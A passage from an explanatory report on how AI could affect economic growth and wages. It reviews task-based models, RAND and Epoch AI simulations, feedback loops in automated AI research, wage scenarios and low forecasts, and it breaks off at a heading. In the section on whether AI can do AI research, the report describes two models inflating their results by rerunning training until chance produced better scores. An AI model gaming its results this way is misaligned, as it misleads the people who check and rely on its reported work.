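Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for two reasons. A review of studies estimating how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole found an average of 0.3. More recent estimates are higher, from about 0.4 to 0.7, but in the task model these figures are upper limits for σ, because they include the extra flexibility that comes from automating more tasks.

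The other reason to think σ is below 1 is the history of computers. If σ were above 1, the share of spending that goes to computing would have kept growing as computing became cheaper. But computers' share of business income rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now use vastly more computing power.

This is good evidence about past technology, but σ could change. Firms that face an expensive weak link can redesign their work to avoid it. Music streaming, for example, removed the need for record shop assistants without automating their job. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues more generally that numbers economists treat as fixed may change as AI improves. However, firms have had decades to reorganise around computers, and the computer share has still fallen.

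A fairly small increase in σ would overturn the slower forecast. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth eventually explodes when machines approach full coverage without reaching it. They divide the automation rate by 1−σ, add 0.5%, and divide the result by 3%, the economy's initial growth rate. Growth explodes if the answer is above 1. With automation at 1.7% a year, the answer is 0.98 if σ is 0.3 and 1.3 if σ is 0.5.

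The latest work has moved in the other direction. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's published article, GDP rises by only 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. That figure fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.3 would give 35%.

### Will the last tasks hold out as long as before?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, each of which people have always had to do in some form. Nobody repaired computers in 1900, but they treat new kinds of work as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. They made this choice because a new essential task would be one more weak link and could easily reduce output. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, and say it gave many of the same predictions.

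A more serious objection is to the assumption that every task on the list is essential. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies that some of these may never matter for growth. An economy could build more chips, robots and power stations without professional sport. This seems right for industrial output but is less clear for GDP, which includes whatever people spend money on. People with very high incomes may well spend much of them on care, teaching and sport.

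The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will raise growth, and it depends on how broad AI's capabilities are. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they cover a period in which engineers automated one task at a time. Bayesian Investor argues that this trend broke about a decade ago, when AI developers moved from single-task systems to systems that carry learning over from one task to another, and the data would hardly show this break yet. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The difficulty of replacing human labour would then no longer matter, and the remaining weak links would be things like energy.

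The fast simulation only partly addresses this. It speeds up every machine, but its pace is based on the computer industry between 1987 and 2017, before general-purpose models existed. If one system can learn most new tasks with little extra work, the past pace of automation is a poor guide to the future.

That condition is far from certain, though. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles. The leading models of late 2026 are very strong at mathematics but still make mistakes when they count objects in a picture. Many physical tasks depend on seeing well, so for capable general robots to arrive by 2030, models would have to improve quickly at the kind of work they now do badly.

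Coey makes a different objection, which is that Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. In reality, inventors should concentrate on the weak links, because these are expensive and whoever removes one can make a fortune. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a related effect, in which machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. This makes a long stall less likely. But some weak links are hard to remove even when the reward is large. Care for elderly people, for example, has been expensive for decades, and no one has automated most of it.

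Coey also doubts that people and machines can only replace each other within a task. A nurse with a good AI assistant may do the same work faster, and AI would then strengthen a weak link without automating it. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.5% a year for human improvement allows for little of this effect. They say they chose it by introspection, guided by how slowly people improved in the historical data.

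### Could many narrow systems cover everything?

The formula gives the same answer whether one system does all the tasks or a thousand systems do one each. Separate machines did nearly all of the automation that Jones and Tonetti measured, but it was slow. At a rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, going from 81% of tasks automated to 99% would take about 170 years.

To speed up growth with narrow systems, developers would have to find every task that matters, including the small ones that appear in no job description. For each, they would need training data and a way to score success. They would also have to connect the systems, since passing work from one to the next is itself a task, and rebuild them whenever the work changed. This effort would easily be worthwhile for common tasks, but often not for a task that a few hundred people do, each in a slightly different way.

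Each system also becomes more expensive to improve as it gets better. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for one job. In a test of sorting items into 500 categories, 1% more training steps increased the human labour the model could replace by about 0.54% at small scale, but by only 0.11% at medium scale. The developer of a general model also faces diminishing returns, but can spread the cost of shared skills such as reading over thousands of tasks.

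Gaps in the collection would make the gain in output much smaller. In an economy of 1,000 equally important tasks with σ at 0.5, 990 working systems multiply output by 100 if other inputs stay fixed. If 50 of those systems are missing, output is multiplied by only about 17.

A general model can also leave gaps, and one weakness may affect many tasks. If it interprets images poorly, people have to keep doing every task that requires looking closely. A narrow vision system could fill some of those gaps, so the cheapest way to cover the last few tasks may be to combine a general model with narrow systems that make up for its weaknesses.

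## What changes when AI can replace workers and researchers, not only help them?

In the task model's growth calculations, workers could move between tasks, but their total number was fixed. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. An AI worker is a program running on computer chips, so a firm can add workers by buying more chips. It could add researchers the same way, and their ideas make everyone else more productive.

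### Workers that money can buy

Many growth models use a version of this formula:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.35. If L and A stay the same, doubling capital raises output by only 27%, because 2^0.35 is about 1.27. A builder who already drives one excavator gains little from a second. If investment can also double the number of workers, output doubles.

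| Capital multiplied by | Output with a fixed workforce | Output if the workforce grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 5 times | 100 times |

With a fixed workforce, growth from investment alone eventually stops. Suppose that each year a country invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out. Once capital reaches five times annual output, all the investment is spent replacing what has worn out.

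Now suppose that investment can also buy AI workers, and that every $100 of machines and AI workers together produces $50 a year. Investing a quarter of that output adds $12.50 and wear removes $5, so the economy grows by 7.5% a year even without new ideas.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) identify labour that can be multiplied in this way as the main cause of explosive growth across a range of standard models. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on full automation, similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

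The word "fully" makes this result depend on breadth. Self-driving taxis give an economy as many drivers as it wants to pay for, but people still have to repair the cars, build the chips and run the power stations. As long as one essential task needs people, the fixed workforce is again a weak link that limits output. Investment can multiply labour in general only if AI and robots can do nearly every task, either as one general system or as a very complete collection of narrow ones.

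### More researchers, more ideas

New ideas raise A, the level of technology. Economists often describe the search for them with an equation like this:

growth rate of A = λ × R ÷ A^d

R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for how productive they are, and λ is a constant. The difficulty parameter d measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. For A to grow at a constant rate, R has to rise as fast as A^d, and A^d grows d times as fast as A. In the long run, therefore,

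growth of ideas = growth of research effort ÷ d

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated a difficulty of 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. At a difficulty of 3, if research effort grows by 1% a year, technology improves by about 0.33% a year and takes about 200 years to double. If research effort grows by 30% a year, technology improves by 10% a year and doubles in about seven years.

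Human research effort cannot grow by 30% a year for long, because the world would run out of people to train, but the number of AI systems doing research could grow that fast for as long as companies kept adding chips or finding ways to run their models more efficiently.

A one-time improvement in tools that help human researchers, rather than replace them, raises growth only temporarily. Suppose a tool makes every researcher 90% more productive overnight. Ideas arrive 90% faster at first, but the easier ones run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. With a difficulty of 3, technology ends up about 24% above its old path, which is a large gain. To raise growth permanently, the tools would have to keep improving quickly.

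### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary economies using a model that includes both multipliable labour and faster research. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and a researcher with AI tools does the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without them. In "Agent World", AI systems also work on their own. Each agent does the work of 1 to 10 ordinary workers or 1 to 20 researchers, and the number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has.

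Hardware gets 15% cheaper each year, until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware, which represents AI building or improving more AI.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The share of GDP invested in computing hardware, for example, varies from 0.3% to 10%. Both worlds start from the same position in 2025.

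| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Its average GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's in the results table, but the ratio appears elsewhere in the report as 3.6 times, "three times" and "nearly four times".

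All of these ratios are averages, pulled up by a few runs in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. The median growth rates are a better guide to a typical run. After 20 years, an economy growing at 4.6% a year is about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%.

The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. This number varies a thousandfold between runs, and Sytsma calls the range "highly speculative". The share of GDP invested in hardware and the productivity of AI researchers have the next largest effects.

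The gains also depend heavily on what share of researchers are AI agents. Growth barely rises when that share is below a quarter, but when it is 90% or more, Agent World grows at least 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045. In some passages of the report, the advantage is 25 or 30 points.

Tool World does better than Agent World in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In these runs agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. The result is probably due partly to Sytsma's equation for research in Agent World, which leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers. An economy with a few poor agents therefore does worse in the model than one with good tools, although a real economy could use both.

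### What the RAND comparison leaves out

RAND's model makes Tool World, but not Agent World, depend on the size of the human population, so the direction of its result is close to guaranteed. Sytsma acknowledges this and calls the result unsurprising. The size of the gap between the two worlds is more informative, but several of the model's assumptions make it larger.

In the model, AI tools help only researchers. An accountant or nurse with an AI assistant produces no more than before until the researchers' new ideas reach them. This is a large part of why two decades of AI tools make Tool World only 3% richer than a world with no AI. Tools that also made ordinary workers more productive would narrow the gap between Tool World and a world where AI can replace workers and researchers.

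The parameter for the difficulty of finding ideas is also much lower than 3. In Sytsma's version of the idea equation, it is about 0.5, so in the long run a given rise in research effort speeds up technology about six times as much as it would at 3. This helps Agent World far more, because its research effort can grow much faster.

In the model, agents are also always at least as productive as the average worker, since the range for their productivity starts at 1. Sytsma notes that existing systems may fall below that. The model's agents can replace people in any job, so the economy has no weak links, or jobs that limit output because AI can't do them.

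On breadth, the report's biggest problem is that it treats "narrow" and "assistive" as the same thing, describing Tool World as a collection of narrow systems and Agent World as possible AGI. But a Waymo car is narrow and replaces a driver, while a general chatbot can help with almost any office job without replacing anyone. The report models neither an economy full of narrow autonomous systems nor one full of general assistants. The 3.8 points therefore measure the effect of AI replacing people instead of helping them, and don't show how much of the gain needs a general system.

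Finally, Sytsma assumes that agents reliably do what people want and that displaced workers cause no disruption. The gap therefore estimates the gain if everything goes well. To make up for the output lost by 2045, the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP. The low figure applies to a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to a small chance of enormous wealth. The sum is large, but many people would pay more to avoid even a modest risk of permanent catastrophe.

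### Growth before full automation

RAND's agents can do every job from the start, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI as taking over tasks gradually. Investment pays for chips and better software, which let AI do more tasks at lower cost. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

GATE also includes weak links. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

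In the model's default runs, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho found this surprising and added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

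The earlier formula for free tasks shows how this is possible despite weak links. If σ is 0.5 and workers do not move, making 40% of the economy free raises output by two-thirds. If that happens over four and a half years, output grows 12% a year. At the pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past, the same gain would take about 30 years, or 1.7% growth a year. The calculation is much simpler than GATE, but it suggests that the argument over growth is largely about how quickly AI takes over new tasks.

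GATE's pace is not credible as a forecast. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. By comparison, Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the biggest investors in AI, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026. Including the factors that slow developers and investors reduces the recommended investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what anyone is spending. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons for the gap, including regulation and the cost of robots, but cannot identify the main one.

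Two features of GATE make fast growth easier. The model counts tasks as automated once AI can do them, whether or not any firm uses AI for them, and it does not treat robotics separately, so manual work is no harder to automate than office work. But it leaves out technological improvements unrelated to AI, and including them would make growth faster.

### When does research speed itself up?

Research effort can grow because a company buys more chips, or because research produces better AI, which then does more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when this second process would make growth accelerate without limit. In their model, progress in one field, such as software, makes research in others, such as chip design, more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if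 these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

In a simplified version with a single field, suppose that each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by m%. Under the idea equation, the growth rate is then proportional to A^m ÷ A^d. If m is greater than d, each improvement takes less time than the last, but if m is less than d, each takes longer and the burst of progress fades.

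For example, suppose 1% better software makes AI researchers 1% more productive, so m is 1. If the difficulty of software research is 1.4, the loop fades. But if the extra income from better software also pays for 0.6% more research effort, m rises to 1.6 and growth explodes. These numbers are illustrative, and the difficulty of software research may be quite different from that of research across the whole economy.

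In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields. Output in the simulation heads to infinity (a singularity) within six years. Weak links do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

That result requires much less breadth than RAND's Agent World. An AI that could do everything a software researcher does, and hardly anything else, would fall far short of AGI by most definitions but could still start the process. It would need considerable breadth within software research, though. Epoch AI divides the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks.

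The strength of these loops in practice is very uncertain. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a chance of about 50% that automated software research could keep accelerating on its own. Its estimate is about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI and robots increase chip production. These are judgements, but their order fits the theory, since building more chips uses labour that can be multiplied and depends less on finding new ideas.

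### Can AI do AI research yet?

The best direct test so far is *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October. Owen and Bye asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of refining a language model after its initial training. The target was the improvement from a method human researchers had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI training chips.

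Neither AI method came close to matching the human one. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. For the same training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A person therefore had to check everything, and checking can itself become a weak link.

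Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method but still did not match it. This suggests that they have difficulty carrying out an idea well, not only coming up with one. The test covers only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year ago would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July test with a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results.

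These failures came in a different kind of research from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check every step of a proof, but a new training method needs slow, expensive experiments with noisy results, and someone has to judge which results mean anything. AI may therefore take over some kinds of research long before others.

AI companies' own figures show heavy use of AI in research but are less informative about how much faster research goes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 25% in 2024. In Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but adds that such figures alone do not measure research progress. For example, if writing code took up 30% of a researcher's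 time and became instant, research would go at most 1.4 times as fast.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, though its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, notes that Google's documentation lists Argon as below Google's danger thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research.

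By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI's self-improvement is driving the recent leap in Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credits it with the faster pace of development (Mint, 2026, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*).

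The October figures may have been out of date by the time of the interview, because Google released another model, Neon, in November. But neither account of the interview includes a measurement, and the head of a company competing for customers has reasons to sound optimistic, so the October figures deserve more weight.

The two statements could also both be true. In the idea equation, research effort has to keep growing to hold progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort without making Google's index rise any faster. Progress that kept accelerating without accelerating spending on chips and staff would be the sign of a loop strong enough to explode.

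In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the organisation's standard for an employee. RAND's Agent World assumes agents at least as productive as the average worker. The best models of late 2026 did not reach that level at Epoch AI, though it is a small research group and its work is not typical of the economy.

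## What happens to wages when AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers move to?

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and wages have risen anyway. A power loom puts weavers out of work, but it also makes cloth cheaper. Customers spend the savings on other things, many of which only people can make or do, so demand and pay for the remaining human work rise. Some weavers never recover, but workers as a whole end up better off.

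A loom can't do the jobs that displaced weavers move to, but a general AI system might be able to do both an accountant's work and most of the jobs an accountant could retrain for. The extra demand may then be met by more AI instead of by people.

### Why wages can rise and then fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the task model to work out when automation stops helping workers. Automating a task pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. It also pushes wages down by moving workers into those remaining tasks, where labour becomes less scarce.

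The table below applies their formula to an imaginary economy with ten machines for every worker. Each machine produces as much as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
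| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Until machines can do about 70% of tasks, each advance raises wages. Beyond that point, further automation lowers wages even though output keeps growing. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, too few are left to keep labor scarce, so some people do the same tasks as machines and everyone earns what a machine earns.

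Wages can fall suddenly. In an example from Korinek and Suh with σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. A long record of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that the next wave of automation will raise them too.

The table keeps the number of machines fixed. Building more machines raises wages as long as some essential tasks need people, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

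### AI that does office work but not physical work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which AI becomes broad at cognitive work but makes no progress at physical work, for the United States up to 2030. It divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ about 62% of workers, and AI can affect only the tasks in these occupations. The second group is everyone else, including electricians and builders. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, mostly in the second group, and it takes time for a software engineer to become an electrician.

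The paper compares three scenarios. The upper rows of the table show assumptions about 2030, and the lower rows show results, with GDP and wages given relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
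| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Growth per year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Average wage** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Cognitive wage** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other wages** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Labour share (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
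| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all human work, or almost half of today's cognitive work. Cognitive employment falls 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, a loss equal to about 13% of the labour force. Unemployment rises by about 8 percentage points, so well over half of the displaced workers have not found a new job by 2030.

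Electricians and builders gain because the economy is 32% larger and their work is still in demand. But total labour income barely changes, because workers' share of the economy falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises 81%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income.

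The wage figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay for cognitive work fell immediately to the level at which employers would hire everyone, it would end 42% below its path without AI, with almost no extra unemployment. If it adjusted very slowly, it would end about 3% above that path, with 24% of cognitive workers unemployed. The average wage also depends on how easily the economy can add chips, data centres and other capital. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and keep more of the gain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ranges from 9% below its path without AI, if capital is hard to add, to 30% above it, if the supply of capital is unlimited at a constant price.

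The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) identifies Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies. Anthropic sells AI, and a forecast of enormous growth helps it attract customers and investors. It also lobbies on the subject, and argues in a policy document that the main challenge is to share the gains widely. The paper's estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from records of how people use Claude.

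The 18% unemployment rate is poor publicity for the publisher, and the model's structure is standard, so the publisher's interest matters more for the assumptions about 2030. Korinek and colleagues chose those assumptions themselves, and nobody can check them yet. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that they expect to know within the next year or two which path the economy is on. They say AI's measured effects on the labour market have been small so far.

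The model leaves out robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If machines could also wire buildings and lay bricks, displaced office workers would have to compete with them for those jobs.

### If AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh's older model covers this case. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that AI can do harder tasks each year. Long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be. The brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests that there is. If so, AI will eventually be able to do every task without people. If there is no limit, some tasks will always need a person.

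They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks AI takes over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | all of them within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | all of them within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | a large share quickly, then slow progress on the rest | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

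In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Their starting values put the initial wage at about 2.8 times that level, so wages end up roughly 64% lower than they started. This happens even though output eventually grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario, compared with about 2% under business as usual.

If some tasks always remain for humans, wages depend on how fast AI takes over the others. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep rising in the long run if AI takes over less than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse if it goes faster. Narrow machines have stayed far below that limit, since Jones and Tonetti's estimate for past automation was 1.7% a year. To exceed it, AI would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks in less than about four years, which a general system could do if it learned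 many jobs at once. Korinek and Suh assume that $100 of capital can eventually produce $50 a year without human help. If machines were less productive, the limit would be lower.

In one of their extensions, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually fall even when some tasks always need people. In another, AI also speeds up research, and the better technology makes everyone more productive, so wages can start growing again after the collapse.

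### A wage set by the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. An employer can then replace any worker by paying for the computing that does the same job, so in the long run no wage can exceed the cost of that computing. But wages don't fall to zero, because a chip that does a person's job can't do other work at the same time, so computing always has a price.

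The labour share of income does approach zero. Suppose 1 unit of computing could do all the work that people do. If the economy has 9 units of computing, people earn 10% of total income. If it has 99 units, they earn 1%, though their wages haven't changed. Restrepo suggests that governments could distribute the income from computing through a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource like land.

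People may still do some work even then. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, so it may never be worth using computing power to automate it. People would then keep those jobs, but only because they were paid less than it would cost to replace them.

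How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful but AI can't yet do the tasks, each advance in AI can change wages suddenly. When AI takes over reading images, for example, a radiologist can spend more time with patients and may even earn more. When AI can also do the work with patients, the radiologist has no other task to move to, and pay drops to the cost of the computing that does the same work.

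### Do wages collapse or not?

Korinek and Suh predict that wages will collapse if AI can do everything, while Restrepo proves that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about the economy.

Restrepo starts from an economy that uses no computing. Workers could always leave the AI economy, set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so employers competing for their labour must pay them at least that much. In the table of ten machines per worker, this compares the bottom row with the top one, and the wage is 1.0 in both. Korinek and Suh start further down the table, in an economy where machines already do about 61% of tasks. Workers there earn a premium because only they can do the rest, and full automation removes that premium.

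Korinek and Suh's comparison is the relevant one for people working today. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection to Restrepo in *Discussion*, arguing that workers may well lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo's guarantee would still hold after a 64% pay cut if wages remained higher than in a world without computers.

Economists also disagree about scarce resources. In the proof, Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only limits on output. People in a zone without AI would still need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh treat the supply of such resources as fixed, and wages fall in their model as a result.

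None of these papers is fully independent of the others. Korinek co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the Anthropic scenarios, and Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### What might keep wages up?

Economists usually answer with comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it should do the work where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to them, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this argument. The argument guarantees people a positive wage, but not one they can live on. If $3 of computing does an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay that person more than $3 an hour. The argument is more reassuring while AI is expensive. Thompson and colleagues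 cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people for them would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

New kinds of work have also protected wages. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new human tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, and appeared at about half that rate over the next three decades. New work protects wages well when machines are narrow, but much less well when they are general. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old skills, which a general system may already have. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it.

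Slow progress in robotics would support wages for longer. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, pay outside cognitive work rises by a third, but this is partly because displaced office workers can't easily switch to physical jobs. As they retrain, competition brings the two groups' pay together. In the long run the model has a single wage, which typically rises because people still do all the physical work, and how long they keep doing it depends on progress in robotics.

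Work that people value because a person does it could last even if AI can do everything else. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose fans want to see human effort, which computing cannot supply. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as those of priests and judges. They show that with enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after full automation became possible. Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh also think some of these jobs may not last, because human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. Sport and religion employ few people compared with schools, hospitals and care homes, so the effect on wages depends largely on whether parents and patients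 would still pay for a person when a machine was cheaper and at least as good.

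## How much of the disagreement among forecasters is about breadth?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points to about 30 in the GATE model. Much of that gap comes from breadth. In the lowest forecast, AI affects about one task in twenty over ten years, while in GATE it takes over most tasks within two decades. But breadth can't explain all of the disagreement, because many economists still expect modest growth when asked in a survey to assume that AI beats people at most tasks.

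### How a low forecast is built

The lowest forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It is a short multiplication:

1. AI could do or greatly speed up about 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
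4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates in its abstract that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. An earlier draft gave 0.71%, the figure in Cunningham's list. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to under 0.53% because studies of AI at work have mostly looked at tasks that are easy to learn, and harder tasks will probably yield smaller gains.

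The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small percentage saving on one input cuts total costs by that percentage times the input's share of total costs. If flour is 10% of a bakery's costs and gets 20% cheaper, bread costs 2% less to make.

The 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could do, so the forecast holds AI's breadth near its 2023 level for a decade. Cunningham's list shows how much the result depends on the numbers used. The gain is 1.5% by 2035 in the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which has AI affecting about 40% of the economy and keeps Acemoglu's 23%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but choose each number from their own reading of the evidence, and get 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the original.

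### Where the multiplication breaks down

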